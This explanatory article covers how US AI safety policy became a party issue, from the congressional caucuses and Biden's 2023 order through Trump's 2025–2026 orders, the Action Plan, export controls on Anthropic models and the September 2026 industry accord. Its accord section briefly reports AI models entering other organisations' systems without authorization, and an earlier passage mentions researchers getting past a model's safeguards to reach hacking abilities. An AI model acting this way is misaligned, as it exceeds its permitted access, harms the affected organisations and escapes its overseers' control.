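# Party politics and AI safety in the United States, and how the White House talks about AI risk

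## AI safety in American politics before 2025

AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. In the United States, it was for years a subject for specialists and a few members of Congress from both parties. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reviewed members' statements and bills and found that by mid-2026 views about AI in Congress had come to largely follow party lines, with Democrats generally wanting more rules for the industry and Republicans mostly wanting few. Officials in President Donald Trump's administration have dismissed some of the warnings about AI. It is unclear whether they are responding to political opponents or have other reasons.

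### What AI safety covers

AI safety deals with misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do damage, such as breaking into a power company's network. It also deals with accidents, where a system fails at a job people have trusted it with, and loss of control, where a system pursues goals its developers never intended and they cannot easily correct or stop it. Other worries about AI, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), biased decisions about loans or benefits, lost jobs and the electricity that data centres use, usually go under other names. Politicians often discuss all of these together, but the distinction matters because opponents of the best-known AI safety bill of 2024 objected that it dealt with the wrong harms.

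Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing the numbers until the model performs well. Because they do not program each ability, they learn what the finished model can do largely by testing it, and tests can miss things. The abilities are also general. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a company fix them or help a thief exploit them, and one with enough knowledge of biology to be useful in a laboratory might help someone make a weapon. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

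President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 shows fairly concretely which hazards officials had in mind. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of certain powerful models to share the results of any red-teaming tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, whether people could use it to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could copy itself and spread. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

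### How Washington makes rules for AI

A president can act alone through an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. An order has legal force only where the Constitution or an existing statute authorizes it, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's legal basis for his demands on AI companies was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

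A statute lasts longer and is much harder to get. Both the House and the Senate must pass it, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote. Neither party has held 60 seats during the relevant period, so most AI bills need support from both. The main exception is reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a simple majority pass measures on taxes and spending. Members also get AI provisions through by attaching them to large bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

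The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress rarely does this, but it did so for the 2021 defence bill, which contained versions of four AI bills, according to Nextgov's *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus* (2021). Trump had vetoed the defence bill for reasons unrelated to its AI provisions. State governors can also veto bills.

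States make their own laws, and much of the fight over AI safety has taken place in state capitals. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress may also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of pre-emption. An executive order normally cannot pre-empt state law unless a statute authorizes it. If Congress does nothing, the states can still regulate AI, so a politician who wants few rules needs a federal law to stop them, and passing one usually requires the support of 60 senators.

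### The bipartisan start

Congress began with study groups such as the House AI caucus, which John Delaney, a Democrat from Maryland, and Pete Olson, a Republican from Texas, launched in May 2017. Such a caucus is a voluntary group of members who share an interest, and it has no power to write law. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) noted that it was unusual for a caucus to have no clear legislative agenda; the founders mainly wanted to educate their colleagues. The founders later introduced a bill, which the caucus presented as the first of its kind, to set up a federal advisory committee on AI's economic effects.

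The Senate's caucus, founded in March 2019 by Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, was more productive. The Senate AI Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page credits it with 15 bills that became law. Its examples include a national programme to coordinate AI research, rules for the government's own use of AI, a yearly federal study of deepfakes, and AI training for the armed forces. None of these restricted what private developers could build. Portman told Nextgov in January 2021 that "there is no Republican or Democratic position on AI", which was a fair description when the subject had mostly involved research funding and reports.

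OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew the party leadership into AI policy. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, formed a working group with Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. In the autumn of 2023 they held nine forums with more than 150 experts, as Miller, Lennett and Hendrix report in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (2024). The senators published their 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024.

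The roadmap's best-known proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Federal agencies spent about $1 billion on such research in fiscal year 2020, and the commission proposed doubling that every year for five years, which would bring it to $32 billion (Ambrose 2024, *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge*). Actual spending had reached only about $3 billion by 2023, roughly a tenth of the target, so the senators asked for emergency funds to close the gap. Schumer expected defence to need a similar amount in addition.

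The senators were more tentative about safety. They asked Senate committees to define artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can match people across most intellectual work), estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and base a policy on the answers. They also wanted a way to decide when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does information about nuclear weapons. These ideas were serious, but they were requests for more work, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found few calls for explicit guardrails in the document. The harshest reaction in Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) came from Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who thought the road map read as if OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and industry lobbyists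 had written it.

In 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House appointed their own task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Its December report ran to 253 pages and made 85 recommendations, by NOTUS's count. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS that all 24 members had co-sponsored the recommendations and that the work had been fun. The timing was poor for a joint programme because, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) reported, Republicans were about to take full control of Congress and the White House.

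People in Washington disagreed about regulating AI before 2025, but not along party lines. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, by the technology policy consultants Mehlman and Perault (2024), divided them into optimists about regulation, who thought new rules could contain the risks, and sceptics, who expected new rules to stifle start-ups and protect large firms. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote an AI accountability bill with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who had not supported her bills on competition in the technology industry. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, both from California, argued against creating a new federal agency for AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, which rarely agreed, both warned of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them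 to their own benefit.

### The first signs of division

Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, while the Senate's forums were still under way. Its safety section covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad models with abilities that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Companies developing these models had to report their training plans, who owned the model weights, how the companies protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

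Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little under twelve days. All of these rules required informing the government, but the section did not require companies to ask for permission before training or releasing a model.

Much of the order had little to do with frontier models. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on how agencies should use AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a rule applying anti-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes.

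Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump began signalling that he would cancel it, according to Fortune (2024), and in July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) promised the same in its platform. In two sentences, the party called the order "dangerous", said that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and instead supported AI development based on free speech and human flourishing. It did not specify which provisions it meant or mention weapons, testing or loss of control, so the passage shows the party's position on Biden's order more clearly than its position on AI safety.

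The R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* quotes Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank, as saying that such a large unilateral order from Biden had quickly politicised the issue and derailed growing momentum for a bipartisan law. The dates only partly support his claim. The Senate roadmap and all of the House task force's work came after the order, so members clearly kept cooperating. But neither effort had produced a law binding AI developers by the time Biden left office. It is unclear whether Congress would have passed one without the order, though nothing in the caucuses' record suggests it was close.

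The fiercest dispute of the period was in California, mostly among Democrats. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

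An odd coalition supported Wiener's bill. It included the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which does research, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, more than 125 figures from the entertainment industry, and Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump that summer. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did a group of California Democrats in the US House, including Lofgren, Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and Scott Peters. The House members took the unusual step of asking Governor Gavin Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto a state bill that the legislature had not yet passed. According to Government Technology, they argued that the science of understanding and regulating AI was in its infancy, that the bill endangered California's economy for very little gain in safety, and that it focused on the most extreme risks while neglecting deepfakes and disinformation. Many in the industry feared that companies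 might stop releasing open-source models, which anyone may copy and alter, if they were held responsible for what others did with them.

Wiener replied that the state should act before disasters happened, and that Congress was too gridlocked to do so. He also accepted several suggestions from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, dropping a planned new agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He removed the threat of perjury charges and exempted developers who spent less than $10 million adapting a model. The changes did not persuade Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported. Yet Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, remembers her saying in 2023 that AI was the most important issue Congress would face.

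The parties did divide somewhat in the state legislature. KQED reported that an Assembly committee approved the bill along party lines. The full Assembly then passed it by about three to one, according to figures in JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, for reasons that a governor of either party could have given. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, since smaller specialised models might be just as harmful. He also objected that the bill put strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model while ignoring whether it was used in a high-risk setting, and noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

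### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order, as a note in the U.S. Code records.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs an order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that tells his advisers to write an AI action plan.
- **11 February 2025:** Vice President JD Vance speaks at the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **28 April 2025:** The House passes the Take It Down Act, on non-consensual intimate images, by 409 votes to 2.
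- **22 May 2025:** The House passes a budget bill that would block most state AI regulation for ten years.
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strip the ten-year block from the budget bill.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **August 2025:** Technology investors and executives launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates).
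- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a California law on frontier developers.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models.
- **Mid-2026:** A Republican and a Democrat in the House introduce a bill joining national safety guidelines to pre-emption, NOTUS reports, and Trump signs an order adding some oversight of AI companies.
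- **September 2026:** Heads of technology companies call for AI regulation, the subject of PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).
- **3 November 2026:** Voters elect a new Congress in the midterm elections.

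## What a light-touch federal AI policy means

A light-touch policy imposes few binding duties on AI developers and relies on existing law and voluntary commitments. "Light-touch" is a common label for the Trump administration's approach. The administration's own phrase is "minimally burdensome", which its December 2025 order and March 2026 proposals to Congress use but do not define. Trump was more concrete in September 2026, when he told reporters that AI executives had agreed on "self-regulation" and that the country "automatically" had regulation from the Justice Department and the FBI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

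### Four official texts

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and its reporting rules for developers lapsed. Three days later he signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order that required three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. If they couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant all available exemptions in the meantime. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

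All of these instructions went to officials. According to *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, the order applies mainly to the government rather than private companies. Trump did not replace the reporting rules, so no presidential order now required a company to tell the federal government that it was training a model above Biden's threshold.

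*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is a list of recommendations to federal agencies, and most have no force until an agency acts. The first recommendations are deregulatory. Agencies would ask businesses which federal rules hinder AI, then revise or repeal those that do so unnecessarily. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, would review investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". When awarding AI funding, agencies would consider how heavily a state regulates AI.

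The plan also contains more on AI safety than its tone suggests. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends a military research programme on interpretability (the study of how models arrive at their outputs) and methods of control. It also calls for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test how useful frontier models are for cyberattacks and for making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the sections on evaluation, interpretability and standards.

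But CAISI would do this testing "in partnership with" the developers, and the plan does not require developers to test models, publish safety plans or report accidents. Its strictest safety measure would require any institution with federal research money to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. The White House wanted this requirement enforced because it did not think voluntary attestation was enough. The one comparable requirement for AI developers, to ensure that language models they sell to the government are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias", has little to do with safety.

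On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with those laws would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.

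The order did not cancel any state law or impose any duties on developers. But in it, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. If the commission adopted one, developers could have a binding federal duty to disclose, roughly like the one Trump had abolished in January, though the required disclosures might be quite different.

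He also asked two advisers to draft proposals for Congress. The proposals became the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published on 20 March 2026. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the White House had mostly used earlier documents to set strategy, but used this one to ask Congress for legislation. The framework has seven parts, or pillars.

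| Pillar | Main requests to Congress | New duties for AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Age checks, parental controls, and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm | Yes |
| Communities | Protection from higher power bills, faster permits for data centres, action against AI scams, expertise on frontier models in security agencies | Possibly, on power costs |
| Creators | Possible collective licensing and protection against digital copies of a person's voice or likeness; courts to settle whether training on copyrighted work is legal | Possibly, on digital copies |
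| Free speech | A ban on federal pressure to alter content for political ends, and a means of redress | No |
| Innovation | Test settings with relaxed rules, open federal data, no new AI regulator | No |
| Workforce | AI training in existing programmes, studies of how jobs change | No |
| Pre-emption | A national standard in place of state laws that impose "undue burdens" | No |

On one reading, the White House calls for new federal action in five of the seven pillars and mainly limits regulation in only two, those on innovation and pre-emption. The National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* similarly found a preference for a larger federal role. These readings are better evidence that the White House wants Washington to act than of how heavily it would regulate the industry, since the free-speech pillar restrains the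 government itself and the workforce pillar specifies "non-regulatory methods". Only the pillar on children clearly puts new duties on AI companies.

The policy mentions frontier models once, in its section on communities. It recommends that Congress ensure national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand these models and plan for their risks, in consultation with developers. It also says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers when someone else uses a model unlawfully. This would seem to end laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States would keep their general laws against fraud and child abuse, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. Congress would therefore take frontier safety away from the states without imposing any federal safety duties on developers.

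### No regulation, pre-emption and industrial support

AI is still regulated under a light-touch federal policy, though people sometimes use the term to mean that it isn't. Someone who uses a model to break into a bank's computers commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand, and in June 2026 Trump told the attorney general to prioritise such cases. He also signed the Take It Down Act, which covers AI-generated images. The administration has accepted rules against particular harms, but it has mostly resisted general duties on developers before any harm occurs, and those duties are the main subject of frontier safety laws.

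Pre-emption concerns which government makes the rules. Congress could replace every state law with a strict licensing system, or it could regulate lightly and let the states do as they liked. The Action Plan's language was fairly close to the second approach, since it promised not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". But its funding condition amounted to a "soft moratorium" on state AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*. Two months after the plan, California enacted SB 53. A light federal policy could then keep the burden on frontier developers light only if the federal government also dealt with the states, and by December Trump was preparing to sue them.

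The government is very active, however, in supporting industry. The Action Plan would open federal land to data centres, exempt many of them from lengthy environmental review, continue funding chip factories and help companies sell complete packages of American AI abroad. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* (2025), a law firm's summary, also lists the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, among that year's actions. The plan would also tighten export rules, with new controls on chipmaking equipment and possibly the use of location features to check where advanced chips end up. Citizens Against Government Waste, a group that campaigns for lower spending, titled its report on AI *The Smart Play Is Stay Out of the Way*, as its *White House Releases Framework for AI* notes, but the administration has not taken that approach to industrial support.

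### The order of 2 June 2026

According to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, plans for a federal order on AI and cybersecurity followed Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that appears to be very good at finding software flaws. Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because he thought the text might make the country lose its lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

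The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins with a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

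Officials had 60 days to set all this up. Before the May draft, some of them had publicly compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. But both the draft and the final text barred officials from using the order to create a compulsory licence or permit, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The biggest change from the draft was the time allowed. The draft had set a maximum of 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

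The June order seems to have changed policy somewhat less than *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) suggests. The Action Plan had already recommended federal tests of frontier models. Under the order, a developer that refuses to take part breaks no rule, so the policy was still light by the definition used here. But the order also gave the tests a timetable and put the NSA in charge of deciding which models mattered, which worried some people who favour light regulation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told CBN that the order was a step in the right direction, but that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

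### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did act against Anthropic, using a different power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

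The legal basis was unusual too. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. Officials had previously focused on chips and model weights. Now they treated a model itself as a controlled item, and letting someone use it counted as an export.

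A company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and reach the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which in its view did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had called that same week for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, but said this action did not follow the principles of fair, fact-based regulation. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replied that some things were more important than revenue and "pre-IPO valuation". Anthropic and the Pentagon had already fallen out that year, when Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic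 surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and the government put the company on a supply-chain blacklist.

In a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence for Mythos 5. The letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The law did not require the developer to comply, but it is hard to know how free a company feels to refuse such a request two weeks after the government has forced a competitor's models offline.

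A government can have light general rules and still intervene heavily in single cases, as this one did in June 2026. The two may be connected. A government with no general procedure for dangerous models still has to act when it believes it has found one, and it will probably use whatever power is available, even one that Congress wrote with other goods in mind. Companies can read a general rule beforehand, argue about it and plan for it, but Anthropic had no such chance. However, Londoño's warning does not prove that Commerce was punishing an opponent. The department gave a security reason and relaxed the order within two weeks.

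### The September accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. By then, several developers had admitted losing control of their models in testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

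The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the model itself
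- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

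The accord covers more of AI safety than the June order, which was about cybersecurity, and it deals directly with loss of control. But it is much less binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties or means of enforcement and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The auditors report to the company's own board, whereas Biden's order at least required developers to send their test results to the government.

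Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight, but that supporting outside evaluators was a real change for an administration whose officials had distrusted them. Several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use such evaluators, so the accord probably changed the White House's position more than those companies' behavior. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change in terminology that did not alter anyone's duties.

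Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said that he would name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The committee would be very different from the AI Litigation Task Force, whose government lawyers supervise states rather than companies. If it could only read reports and give advice, it would easily fit a light-touch policy. If it could demand documents or delay a release, it would be close to a regulator, and Congress would almost certainly have to grant those powers.

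### The case for a light touch

Supporters argue that AI is too young for detailed rules because officials cannot yet know which uses will be valuable or which precautions will work. They say early rules are likely to stop good products and miss real dangers. The Action Plan said AI was too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It also quoted Vance's argument in Paris that heavy regulation would help established firms, which can afford the lawyers. The Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’* welcomed the review of existing rules for similar reasons.

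The point about established firms is strongest against broad laws that cover every business using AI. It is weaker against rules for frontier developers, because legislators can exempt everyone else. California's failed SB 1047, for instance, had a cost threshold that few start-ups would reach.

Competition with China is another reason for the light touch. In the White House's view, the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain military and economic power, so delays from slow approvals at home are a security risk. The Action Plan also treats the American lead as a reason for the government to test American models and study their dangers closely, since rivals will soon have models with similar dangers.

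In his December order, Trump argues that "50 different regulatory regimes" are particularly hard on start-ups and that some state laws reach beyond the states' own borders. He also objects to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to give false answers. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* adds that without a national law, the strictest states, chiefly California and New York, would in effect set policy for everyone. This is a good argument for one national standard, but it does not show that the standard should be weak, since a strict federal law would replace the differing state laws just as well.

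### The main objections

The most basic objection is that fraud and hacking laws punish people after they have done damage. These laws work tolerably well when the damage is limited and there is someone to prosecute. They help less if a model makes a biological weapon easier to build or breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. Developers can take precautions before release, but the federal policy lets them decide which ones, and a company that skips a costly test may gain on a competitor that runs it. Some of the companies apparently see this problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both pushed for government guardrails, NDTV Profit reports.

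A supporter can answer that companies already have strong reasons to avoid a disaster, and that the September accord gives them another by adding auditors. That answer would be stronger if outsiders could see the audits. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, reacted to the accord by calling Trump unserious about the risks of AI.

Critics also doubt that the government can do even the modest amount it has promised. Raj Korpan, writing in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, saw a move away from safe and accountable AI towards rapid deployment by private companies. He also pointed out that the plan gives the National Science Foundation a long list of jobs, including work on test facilities and interpretable AI, while the administration was "gutting" the agency. Weakening the agency matters more under a light-touch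 policy than it might under a stricter one, because when developers do not have to prove that their models are safe, the government depends on its own experts to notice unsafe ones.

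## What it means for an issue to become partisan

The arguments for and against light regulation of AI don't naturally belong to either party. California Democrats asked their governor to veto SB 1047, and Trump signed an accord that provides for outside audits of AI companies. People who still say that AI safety has become partisan could mean that politicians now fight about it, that voters' opinions have moved further apart, or that voters' opinions now line up with their parties.

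### Politicisation, polarisation and sorting

Politicisation occurs when politicians and parties begin to publicly argue over a matter previously left to specialists. Polarisation occurs when two groups' opinions move further apart, as when supporters and opponents of regulation both harden their views. In party sorting, people's views line up with their party without becoming more extreme.

Suppose ten Democrats and ten Republicans rate how strictly the government should regulate AI, from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban). At the start, half of each party answers 4, leaning against rules, and half answers 6, leaning towards them, so the two camps are 2 points apart. The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. Here it is zero because each answer comes from half of each party.

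| What changes | Democrats' answers | Republicans' answers | Distance between camps | Party gap | Do politicians fight about it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | five 4s, five 6s | five 4s, five 6s | 2 | 0 | No |
| Politicisation only | five 4s, five 6s | five 4s, five 6s | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Polarisation only | five 1s, five 9s | five 1s, five 9s | 8 | 0 | No |
| Sorting only | one 4, nine 6s | nine 4s, one 6 | 2 | 80 | No |
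| Sorting and polarisation | one 1, nine 9s | nine 1s, one 9 | 8 | 80 | No |

With politicisation alone, party leaders attack each other over AI, but voters take no notice. With polarisation alone, everyone feels more strongly, but both parties remain evenly split. With sorting alone, the twenty voters still give ten 4s and ten 6s, but nearly all the 6s now come from Democrats.

The last two rows have the same party gap. If a poll asked only whether people leaned towards rules, 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans would say yes in both cases, even though voters in one row hold mild views and those in the other are near the ends of the scale. A growing party gap is therefore good evidence of sorting, but not of anyone becoming more extreme.

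To detect polarisation, a pollster has to ask the same graded question at two different times and see whether people have moved away from the middle. Sorting appears as a closer link between party and opinion while the overall spread of answers stays the same. Interviewing the same people both times is better still, because it shows whether they changed their opinion to match their party or their party to match their opinion. The evidence for politicisation is in bills, speeches, campaign advertisements and news coverage, and a poll of voters would not detect it.

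Sorting seems to account for much of what people call polarisation in the United States. Kenworthy argues in *The Good Society* that Americans have sorted but have not moved away from the centre in their political views.

Some scholars define politicisation more broadly. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) takes three conditions for it from earlier research: opposed positions on the issue, intense media coverage, and a public that thinks the issue matters. The researchers used a language model to sort news articles from January 2022 to October 2024 by the AI risks they covered. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones about its social, economic and environmental effects. Misuse is part of AI safety, but most of those other effects are not, so before Trump's second term the right-leaning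 press paid more attention to at least one part of AI safety than its politics might suggest. However, the researchers could collect only articles that were free to read, which made up under a fifth of those they had identified across six countries.

### How a new issue acquires sides

When an issue is new, legislators have few party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders that supporters or opponents use to decide what to think about it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied state legislatures when AI was at roughly this stage. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. They also traced five state laws, grouped into four cases, through hearings, debates and votes.

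| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when an employer uses AI to review video interviews | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race when AI alone decides who gets an interview in person | A small group of Republicans against |
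| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers to test their own pricing systems for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and schools, and interim rules for its use | Bipartisan, with Republicans split |

Jacobson and her co-authors looked for four possible triggers of party conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which established policy area (a "subsystem" in political science) the issue becomes attached to. Criminal justice, for instance, has its own experts, lobby groups and long-running disputes, and all of them can become part of the debate over a bill about software in courtrooms.

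**Problem definition.** Legislators of both parties agreed in general terms about AI's risks. Among those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% thought AI needed careful management. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern rather than something that would not be too hard to deal with.

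Agreement was harder once legislators named a particular risk. In Idaho, the Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, first wanted courts to use only tools that had been shown to be free of bias. Opponents denied that the software considered nationality, and a defence lawyers' representative said the existing bail system was the real injustice. Chaney then dropped the bias test and asked only that people be able to see inside the "black box", and the bill passed unanimously. Illinois moved in the opposite direction, from a 2019 law about telling applicants that AI was involved to a 2021 amendment that addressed race, at which point opposition appeared.

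**Policy tools.** The parties differed much more over how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans (53%) wanted the government to monitor and encourage companies without formally regulating them, and 8% would have let the industry regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own expertise in AI. Yet 45% of all legislators supported compulsory risk assessments for certain AI products, and support did not differ significantly by party.

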